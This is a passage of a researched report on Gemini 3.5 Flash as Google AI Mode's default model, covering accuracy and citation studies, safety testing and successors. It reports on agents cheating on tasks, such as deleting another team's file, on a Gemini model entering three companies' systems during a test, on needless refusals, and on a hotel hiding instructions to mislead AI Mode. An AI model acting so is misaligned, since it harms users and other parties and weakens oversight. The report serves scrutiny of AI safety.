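The Gemini 3 Flash row comes from the same calculation, and its 54% accuracy matches the figure Artificial Analysis listed for that model in March 2026. The index and accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro are published figures, and the rest of its row is calculated from them.

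Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 11 points on the index almost entirely by guessing less. Its share of wrong answers fell by 13 points, and its share of correct answers fell slightly. When Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, it had the highest score of any model on the index, which Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed to its accuracy and not to a low hallucination rate.

The model answered 29% of these questions wrong, but that rate may not apply to ordinary questions, because Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The model's knowledge cut-off of January 2025 probably made little difference, since fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts first published in 2025.

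### How newer models compare

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* later listed Carbon at 4% too, at the medium setting. The firm introduced this version of the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with the 61% from May. But models mostly got the removed questions right, and the hallucination rate excludes right answers, so most of the fall is probably real.

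A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%, but its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it probably declines most of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% correct and an index of 67, which means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. That is close to the rate for 3.5 Flash, although Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer than half as many wrong answers.

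### Does this matter if the model can search?

The model's own knowledge matters less in AI Mode than in a chatbot without search, because the retrieved pages supply many of the facts. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If it doesn't recognise an abbreviation in the question, for instance, it may search for the wrong thing.

The tendency to guess probably matters most when a search finds nothing useful. Suppose none of the retrieved pages shows whether the Kraków flight runs in October. If the test results carried over to AI Mode, Gemini 3 Flash would nearly always have given the parent a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash would have done so about six times in ten. The real figures could be quite different, since Google's instructions to the model in AI Mode may make it more or less likely to decline to answer.

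### Three large tests of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test AI Overviews on questions with known answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, collected AI Overviews for searches that were trending on Google. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), from Northwestern University, studied health questions.

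| Study | When | Sample | Model behind the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | October 2025 and February 2026 | 4,326 searches for short facts | Gemini 2, then Gemini 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview | Probably Gemini 3 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 16 to 18 September 2026 | 3,611 health questions, of which 3,481 produced an AI Overview | Probably Gemini 3, perhaps 3.5 Flash-Lite for some |

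The last two entries in the right-hand column are inferences from what Google announced about its models for AI Overviews.

Only the health study took place while Gemini 3.5 Flash was the default in AI Mode. Its questions averaged 44 words, so they were more like AI Mode questions than ordinary searches. But the study tested AI Overviews, so its results can't be attributed to 3.5 Flash.

### How often were the answers right?

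Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions from OpenAI. Its software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and converted the image to text. GPT-5 then compared the result with the known answer. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land. These figures cover only the fact each question asked for, so an AI Overview that gave the right birthplace but added a wrong date of birth still counted as correct.

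The Decoder reports that Google said the study had "serious holes". A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own checked version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That answers the complaint about errors well, but not the one about representativeness, because few people search Google for answers to difficult quiz questions. The error rate for everyday questions could well be lower than 9%. It could be higher for a question such as the parent's, which needs several prices and some arithmetic.

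Agnoli and colleagues scored answers to health questions against criteria that doctors had written for each question, because such questions rarely have a one-word answer. An answer gained marks for including what it should and lost marks for mistakes the doctors had listed. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. On a sample that doctors also marked, its marks matched the doctors' marks slightly better than the doctors' marks matched each other.

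| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Available points for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Available points for completeness | 21.6% |
| Answers that passed a general check for factual errors | 93.4% |
| Answers with an inaccurate or harmful claim that doctors had warned about | 22.2% of 2,065 |
| Emergency questions where the answer referred the user to care with the right urgency | 94.9% of 413 |

The 54.2% is low mainly because the answers left things out. Omissions accounted for about 89% of the lost accuracy points, and errors for only 11%. The lists were also meant for somewhat longer answers than AI Overviews give, which probably lowered the completeness score.

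The 22.2% is more worrying. On questions for which doctors had named a specific mistake to avoid, 22.2% of AI Overviews made at least one such mistake. An example is advising blood level checks every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The result for emergencies is much better, but about 21 answers still lacked the right urgency.

An earlier health audit points to a similar weakness. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, it found that the vast majority of AI Overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

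### Do the linked pages support the answers?

Its answers are often inaccurate, though the three studies found widely different error rates, partly because they compared the answers with different amounts of text.

| Study | Claims that the links supported | Text used for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 89% | The full text of every page the AI Overview cited, except social media |
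| Oumi | 67% | The passage each link pointed to, with the page's title and address |
| Agnoli and colleagues | About 57% | The pages cited for that particular statement |

If an AI Overview gives a flight time and links to a paragraph about baggage, but the time appears further down the page, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, while Oumi probably wouldn't. The 89% figure is the better guide to whether a fact appears anywhere in the sources, while the 67% figure is closer to what a reader finds by clicking a link and reading the highlighted passage. Oumi also points out that Google may give the model text that the links don't show.

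Xu and colleagues broke the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, check each one. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. For another 1.4%, the pages disagreed with each other. One AI Overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon that doesn't enter orbit. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. However, the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cautions that the combined 11% depends on which pages the researchers could retrieve and how they judged support. In addition, just over half of the searches were about sports, where the facts are often simple.

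The health study's figure is the least certain. Its checking software, an earlier version of the one Oumi used, found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. Human coders were more lenient, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited included that advice. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link.

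Small error rates for single claims add up over a whole answer. Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per AI Overview. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only 22% of AI Overviews would be fully supported (0.89^13). Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share should be higher. In Oumi's own sample, 39% of AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

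### Better answers with worse links

Between Oumi's two tests, AI Overviews became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. A new model can therefore make answers more accurate but links less useful, so the lower hallucination rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash is weak evidence of whether AI Mode's links got better or worse in May.

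An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the links supported an answer and how it scored for accuracy and completeness. AI Overviews with no links at all scored 40.4% on average, and those with links scored 39.2%. The researchers suggest three possible reasons:

- The model may rely more on its memory than on the retrieved pages.
- Google's system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it.
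- The pages themselves may be out of date or differ from medical consensus.

Health advice in AI Overviews was no better when it came with a link. About 18% of answers to high-risk questions, where people might most want to check the advice, had no links, compared with 6% for low-risk questions. Much of this difference came from very long questions, and it was smaller among shorter ones.

Findings also conflict on the quality of the sources. Xu and colleagues rated the credibility of websites from 0 to 1 and found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results did (0.73 against 0.61). Agnoli and colleagues found the reverse for health, although the differences were small. AI Overviews cited more commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the top five results included more hospitals and government bodies. Both findings may be right, because a first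 page full of social media is easy to improve on, whereas Google has long applied strict standards to health results.

### Tests of AI Mode itself

The tests of AI Mode published in the summer and autumn of 2026 covered narrower problems. On 2 September, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* that the same products were on average 21.6% more expensive in AI Mode than in ordinary search. A month later, *Think AI found the best deal?* (Broderick, 2026) described a ProductRise study, possibly the source of Tangermann's figure, which suggested that AI Mode may not always find the lowest price.

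AI Mode was probably running on 3.5 Flash if the price tests took place that summer. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* doesn't list AI Mode among the places where that model was available. The model may not have caused the high prices, though, because Google's systems choose which product listings it receives. A high price can also be accurate, and it is a bad answer only if the user wanted the cheapest offer, as the parent in Manchester did.

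In July, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a report on children's use of AI Mode and AI Overviews. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and analysed more than 2,100 AI responses. They found several problems, including inaccurate information (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Google replied that the report used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). Searches designed to expose problems can show that they exist, but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

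### How many wrong answers is that?

After the New York Times test, several publications multiplied its 9% error rate by the size of Google Search. Search Engine Land used a total of 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That would require an AI Overview on every search. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Share of searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
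|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7%, as Xu and colleagues measured | 62 billion | 7 million |

The middle row matches the upper estimate of 225 billion a year in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026). The bottom row may be too low because it is based on trending searches, which are often just a name or a sports fixture. Xu and colleagues found that 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview. All three rows assume, probably too pessimistically, that AI Overviews are wrong as often on everyday searches as they were on SimpleQA.

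AI Mode's error rate and number of questions are both unknown. The next table uses the two loads from the earlier calculations, 75 million and 1 billion questions a day.

| Assumed share of wrong answers | Wrong answers a day at 75 million questions | At 1 billion questions |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6.8 million | 90 million |
| 1% | 750,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 75,000 | 1 million |

Even an error rate of 0.1% could mean a million wrong answers a day. But someone who asks one question a day would get about 33 wrong answers a year at a 9% error rate, four at 1%, and one about every three years at 0.1%. Many of these would do no harm, such as a wrong release date for a film, but a wrong dose of medicine could do a lot. The totals don't separate harmless errors from harmful ones.

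At this scale, a small difference in accuracy between two models also affects many people. The rise from 85% to 91% in Oumi's test would mean 60 million fewer wrong answers for every billion questions.

### Did Google publish an accuracy figure for the new model?

Google published no accuracy figure for AI Mode when it changed the default model in May. Google DeepMind's model card for 3.5 Flash includes no results from a test of factual accuracy. The closest test it includes is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions.

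Google was more open about an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it scored 68.8% on FACTS, Google's own set of factuality tests, and 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. It scored 83.8% on the part of FACTS where the model can use a search tool, according to Mashable's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026). That part is the most relevant to AI Mode, and Google could have published 3.5 Flash's score on it.

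Mashable treated scores of 68.8% to 83.8% as the likely accuracy of AI Mode's answers. The scores don't support that estimate, because they come from a different model answering questions chosen to be difficult. The lower score is also based partly on questions about images and questions the model had to answer from memory.

When Mashable asked about the missing data, a Google spokesperson said that hallucination rates "have steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance" and that the company was working on factual accuracy. The spokesperson gave no rate for 3.5 Flash. The independent result fits the statement, since the model's rate was 31 points lower than its predecessor's. Klaudia Jaźwińska of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism told Mashable that Google owes its users more openness than a chatbot company does, because not everyone who opens a search engine has chosen to use AI.

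## What safety testing did it have before release?

Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash for harmful content, needless refusals and skill at cyber attacks. For other severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, it relied mainly on an earlier assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to be more dangerous than that model. That judgement was probably right, but Google published little of the evidence behind it. The model reached AI Mode's users on the day Google announced it.

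### Tests for harmful content

During development, Google ran automated tests on 3.5 Flash and compared the results with Gemini 3 Flash's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the differences, which are easy to misread because a minus sign means an improvement in some rows and would mean a regression in others. The card marks improvements in blue and regressions in orange, but its footnote says green and yellow. Google DeepMind's July card for Gemini 3.6 Flash has the same five tests and labels each one "Lower is better" or "Higher is better". The table applies those labels to 3.5 Flash.

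| Test | Change from Gemini 3 Flash, in percentage points | Better if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety, text | −3.9 | Lower | Fewer answers that break Google's policies |
| Content safety, several languages | −2.6 | Lower | Fewer answers that break Google's policies |
| Content safety, questions with images | 0 | Lower | No change |
| Tone of refusals | +8.9 | Higher | Better tone when the model declines |
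| Unjustified refusals | +0.8 | Lower | Slightly more needless refusals |

Google needs the last test because a model that refused every question would never break a content policy. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, for instance, usually wants to avoid an accident. In its launch post, Google wrote that stronger safeguards made the model less likely to "mistakenly refuse to answer safe queries". That may be true of questions about weapons and hacking, which those safeguards cover, but the general test showed a slight increase in mistaken refusals.

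The card gives only the changes, so it doesn't show how often 3.5 Flash broke a policy. According to the July card, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 5.45 points lower than 3.5 Flash on the multilingual test, so 3.5 Flash must have scored at least 5.45% on that version of the test. That figure doesn't measure how often ordinary answers were harmful, because the test prompts were probably chosen to provoke bad answers. Google's staff also reviewed the flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

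Specialists from outside the model's development team also red-teamed 3.5 Flash by hand, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They found that it was as safe as Gemini 3 Flash or safer, and that it met the child-safety thresholds Google requires for a launch. They also looked for problems that Google's strict policies don't cover and found no "egregious concerns". In the July card, Google places these specialists in its Trust & Safety organisation, so they were not independent of the company.

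The model card doesn't give the child-safety thresholds or the number of attempts. Common Sense Media later ran searches from child accounts and found problems in AI Mode and AI Overviews. Tests of the model alone can miss such problems.

### What is a critical capability level?

A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines such levels for cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. It reaches one of the AI research levels if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

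Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to leave a safety buffer. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's cyber benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to pass the alert threshold.

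### How Google reached its conclusion about 3.5 Flash

The assessment had four steps:

1. In February 2026, Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in full and found that it had reached no critical level.
2. In May, Google compared 3.5 Flash with 3.1 Pro and found no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that mattered for these risks.
3. It inferred that 3.5 Flash was also unlikely to reach any critical level.
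4. Earlier Gemini 3 models had passed the cyber alert threshold, so the buffer no longer protected Google there. It ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and found that the model was below the critical level.

The inference therefore depends on the February results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Most of those results are for Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer.

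| Risk | What Google found for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Past the alert threshold? | Direct test of 3.5 Flash reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and usable information, but too little detail at critical stages | No | No |
| Cyber attacks | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing someone's belief, compared with material not made by AI | No | No |
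| AI research | An average of 1.27 on a set of research tasks, where 1 is the human reference | No | No |
| Misalignment (a model working against human control) | Almost 100% on three tests of awareness of its own situation, but inconsistent on others | No | No |

Google's safety framework allowed it to skip a full assessment of 3.5 Flash. The framework requires one before the first release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro described only the first condition, that the model be materially more capable.

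### Does the inference hold?

The main objection is that 3.5 Flash was much better than 3.1 Pro at agent work. It had a large lead on GDPval-AA, and Google's July card adds two more comparisons. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, 3.5 Flash scored 37% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, they scored 49.7% and 42.6%. Google's framework lists agency and tool use among the abilities that any risk assessment has to cover.

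Google presented Gemini 3.5 in its launch post as a new family and "a major leap forward" for agents, but its model card lists 3.5 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 series. Under the framework, that classification can affect whether the model needs a full assessment.

But a model can get much better at office work without getting better at helping someone make a weapon. 3.5 Flash scored lower than 3.1 Pro on academic questions and abstract puzzles, and its lead on MLE-Bench was modest. The full assessment was also only three months old. 3.1 Pro had stayed below the alert threshold in every area except cyber, which was the only area where Google tested 3.5 Flash again.

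The inference is strongest for weapons, where detailed scientific knowledge matters most. It is weaker for AI research and misalignment, since a model that completes three times as many long software tasks might also have done better on those tests. Google could have run the research tasks again and published the score. Still, a model that failed 63% of the DeepSWE tasks was probably far from being able to replace a research team.

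On 17 April 2026, a month before the launch, Google added "tracked capability levels" to its framework to cover harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers weapons, and another covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to use what it knows about its own situation. Google had assessed 3.1 Pro before these levels existed, and the card for 3.5 Flash reports only on critical levels, so it is also unclear whether either model reached a tracked level. The question is reasonable given 3.1 Pro's results on situational awareness.

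There is also a little outside evidence that the two models behave differently. *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, posted on Google's developer forum, describes conversations about disputes and personal crises. Gemini 3.5 Flash took one side of a dispute after hearing very little about it, and in another conversation it amplified a user's grievance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in the crisis scenario. The test was small and covered behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, so it hardly affects Google's conclusion about critical levels, but it is a reason not to assume that the two models are equally safe in conversation.

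### What the cyber result covers

The additional cyber tests are the best evidence in the frontier assessment, because Google ran them on 3.5 Flash itself. The card gives the conclusion but no score.

Two months later, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented the version fine-tuned for security work. Google DeepMind reported that it "significantly surpassed" the ordinary 3.5 Flash in a test that Google's Big Sleep security team built from complex software such as Chrome and Safari. So further training could make the model considerably better at this work. That doesn't contradict the May result, which was about the model Google released to everyone.

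Critical levels also measure what a model can do, not whether it will stay within the limits of a task. Schoon (2026) reported in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* that Gemini gained access to the internet during a test in May 2026 and entered three companies' systems. This can't be held against 3.5 Flash without knowing which Gemini model was involved. But if it was a released model, Google had judged it to be below the critical level for cyber attacks.

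### Did Google publish a safety card?

Gemini 3.5 Flash has a model card with safety results, dated only "May 2026". In the week of the launch, a newsletter writer complained in *Model Drop* (2026) that Google had released a more capable agent without a safety card. The model card may have appeared after the complaint. The writer also objected that Google hadn't disclosed its "Preparedness Framework classifications", but that framework belongs to OpenAI.

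A milder version of the complaint is fair, because the card gives little detail. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for safety policies, evaluation approach and known limitations, as it does for the model's design. For risks and mitigations, it refers them to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The launch post mentions new interpretability tools that help Google check the model's internal reasoning before it answers, but the card has no results for them.

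*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* had already criticized the 3.1 Pro card for giving only a quick summary of the frontier tests Google ran. The fullest account is the Gemini 3 Pro report from November 2025, six months and two models before 3.5 Flash. It describes tests by outside specialists, who found that the model might save trained people time on chemical and biological tasks but gave less trained people little help. The card for 3.5 Flash mentions no outside testers. Google DeepMind has since published far more about a newer model in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has separate sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests.

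### Instructions hidden in web pages

AI Mode is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the model retrieves. A chatbot without search largely avoids this risk. The model receives Google's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to follow the instructions and treat the passages as information, but it can confuse the two. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that emails, documents and code can also carry hidden instructions.

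A hotel in Kraków could add invisible text to its website telling AI systems to describe it as the cheapest in the city. If the model followed that instruction, the parent in Manchester would get bad advice and could not easily see why. The page would first have to get through Google's ranking systems, which offers some protection.

More can go wrong when the model can also read private data or act for the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns that hidden instructions can make a model mishandle a user's data or permissions. This risk matters for AI Mode users who connect Gmail or Google Photos.

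Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says in general terms that Google runs automated attacks on its own systems, measures how often they succeed and monitors the systems in use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family so far. That September, SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) reported that the security company Tenable had found three flaws in Gemini products, including one in search personalisation and one in a browsing tool. Google fixed them.

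The model card for 3.5 Flash has no result for this kind of attack, a notable omission for a model that reads pages anyone can publish. No developer had solved the problem by the launch. Two months earlier, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) described a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least some of the time.

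### Outside tests of later Gemini models

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. None of the results below are for 3.5 Flash. They come from the tracker and, for 3.8 Flash, from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
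| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, AI Mode's default since November | 18.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |

The test has 25 scenarios in which an agent can take a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In one, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any of the other 19 models. The margins of error are wide, but not wide enough to explain the gap of more than 40 points between 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

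Results differ so much between Gemini models that the figure for 3.8 Flash is a poor guide to 3.5 Flash. The test also matters less for a single search question than for the agents that Google added to Search, which work for longer without supervision. According to Faisal, the newest Gemini models were among the strongest that Gray Swan tested at resisting hidden instructions. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

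## How long was it the default, and what replaced it?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was probably the default model in AI Mode for 177 days, from 19 May to 12 November 2026, when Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced it. Google released three more Flash models in that time, but apparently none of them became the default for people without a subscription. The first, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did as well as 3.5 Flash on a broad set of tests in half the time.

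### The models that followed

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got it in AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July (release) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Probably nobody |
| July | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Everyone, for questions that Google chose to send to it |
| 14 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, in English first |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide |
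| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide |
| Early November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Ultra subscribers, then Pro subscribers by 15 November |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, as the default model |
| 3 December | Gemini 4 Neon | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |

Subscribers got four new models in 51 days, starting with Argon and ending with Neon. *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the first, and *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the last. Neon appeared in the menu next to Hydrogen, which remained the default. According to Southern, Google also uses Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

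Google named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements instead of calling them Flash or Pro. Сизов (2026) reported in *Оновлення пошуку Google обіцяє кращі відповіді на найскладніші запитання*, a Ukrainian news article, that Hydrogen replaced Flash as the fast, cheaper model and that Google recommended Argon and Carbon for deep reasoning. The new names don't make the models' ranking clear. Argon is the heaviest of the four elements, but Gemini 4 Argon scored one point below Hydrogen on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

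### Did another Flash model become the free default?

Google's announcements suggest that neither Gemini 3.7 Flash nor 3.8 Flash replaced 3.5 Flash as the default. Google brought 3.7 Flash to AI Mode for subscribers a day after the model's release (Southern, 2026, *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search*). Less than three weeks later, subscribers could also choose 3.8 Flash by tapping a plus icon and opening the model menu (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash*).

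Google's publicity for Hydrogen also suggests that most people were still using 3.5 Flash. Google compared Hydrogen with 3.8 Flash to show how much faster the new model was. But a Google image comparing two models' answers shows Hydrogen beside 3.5 Flash, according to the caption in Лазовский's *Google выпустила Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, an article on the Russian site Lifehacker. Google would otherwise have had little reason to choose a model from May for that image.

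This doesn't settle the question. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3.7 Flash rolling out in Google Search* that 3.7 Flash was "first" rolling out to subscribers, which leaves room for a wider release later. Google also doesn't announce every change prominently. It took a reply from Rajan Patel, a vice-president of engineering for Search, to confirm that Flash-Lite was answering some queries.

If Google replaced 3.5 Flash earlier without announcing it, the change could have come at any time from 21 July, when Google released 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash was therefore the default for between 63 and 177 days. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, was the default for 153 days.

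Google may have kept 3.5 Flash because replacing it with 3.6 Flash would have saved little on ordinary searches. At list prices, the example question costs 4.8 cents with 3.5 Flash and 4.5 cents with 3.6 Flash. The newer model saves more on agent tasks, in which a model writes far more text.

### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro?

In May, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the model doesn't seem to have reached AI Mode. Google probably dropped it in favour of Gemini 4. The two new models Google offered paying subscribers in August and September were both Flash, which would have been an odd choice if a newer Pro model had been ready. The next large model in AI Mode was Gemini 4 Argon, which arrived in October.

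By late November, Google was calling Carbon its "new frontier model in Search", and its overview of new Search features didn't mention 3.5 Pro. Subscribers who had expected a stronger model in June therefore seem to have waited until October for one from the larger tier.

### What its successors show about 3.5 Flash

The next table combines measurements from three months. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the calculation for the example question uses list prices at the time. For Hydrogen, the score comes from Лазовский and the price from Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026), a post on a small technology blog.

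| Model | Measured in | Index score | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Price per million tokens read / written | The example question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | July | 50 | 2.7 | $0.59 | $1.50 / $9.00 | 4.8 cents |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | 50 | 1.3 | $0.50 | $1.50 / $7.50 | 4.5 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July | 36 | 0.6 | $0.09 | $0.30 / $2.50 | 1.1 cents |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | 56 | 2.2 | $0.40 | $0.75 / $3.75 | 2.25 cents |
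| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 59 | 2.5 | $0.58 | $0.75 / $3.75 | 2.25 cents |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 51 | – | – | $1.50 / $7.50 | 4.5 cents |

Only rows from the same month are safe to compare. The 50 for 3.5 Flash comes from the June version of the index. Gemini 3.6 Flash had 50 points in July but 52 in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Hydrogen's 51 is apparently on an even newer scale, so it doesn't mean Hydrogen is weaker than 3.8 Flash.

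The July comparison is the most useful one for 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis attributed the halved time to two things, fewer tokens and faster output. It measured 304 tokens per second for 3.6 Flash. If 3.5 Flash had written at that speed instead of the 219 measured for it later, its average task would have taken

2.7 × 219 ÷ 304 = 1.9 minutes

The rest of the reduction, from 1.9 minutes to 1.3, must have come mostly from writing less or taking fewer steps. So 3.5 Flash used many of its tokens on work that didn't raise its score, which fits its 49 turns per task on GDPval-AA and the complaints about unnecessary tool calls.

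Gemini 3.6 Flash writes less than 3.5 Flash but scored 72 Elo points higher on professional tasks in the revised GDPval-AA, enough to win about 60% of comparisons between the two. It scored three points lower on Humanity's Last Exam.

Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash then raised the score, and Google halved their token prices until the end of the year. They also did more work per task, which the discount obscures. At standard prices, a task would have cost about $0.80 with 3.7 Flash and $1.16 with 3.8 Flash. 3.8 Flash wrote about 48,000 tokens per task, 30% more than 3.7 Flash, and took more turns on agent tests. Its largest gain was on a test of tool use, where it rose 12 points to 45%.

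At its low thinking level, though, 3.8 Flash scored 52 in 0.8 minutes, for $0.24 per task. That equalled 3.6 Flash's September score at the high thinking level, in roughly a third of the time. Since 3.6 Flash had matched 3.5 Flash in July, Google probably took less than four months to reach 3.5 Flash's level with far less thinking.

Google said that Hydrogen made up fewer than a fifth as many claims as 3.8 Flash, according to Лазовский. This comparison doesn't give a rate for 3.5 Flash, but it suggests that Google still saw guessing as a problem in its Flash models in the autumn, even though 3.5 Flash had reduced it.

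### What Google said Hydrogen improved

Google called Hydrogen its biggest model upgrade to Search yet. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) summarises the announcement by Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Search. Google claimed three main improvements:

- **Complicated questions:** Search can handle several requests at once, very specific requirements and typing errors that are hard to interpret.
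- **Query fan-out:** The model understands a question better before it writes the searches, which brings in links from a wider range of sites.
- **Visual answers:** Users see more images, comparison tables and tools made for their question.

The parent in Manchester could type "cheapst Lisbon krakow or athns, 4 of us, direct, flat w washing machine" and expect AI Mode to handle every part. Google said the better understanding applied in all the AI Mode languages its models support. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search* (Sood, 2026) gives a similar example of someone who wants a light laptop with long battery life that can also edit video.

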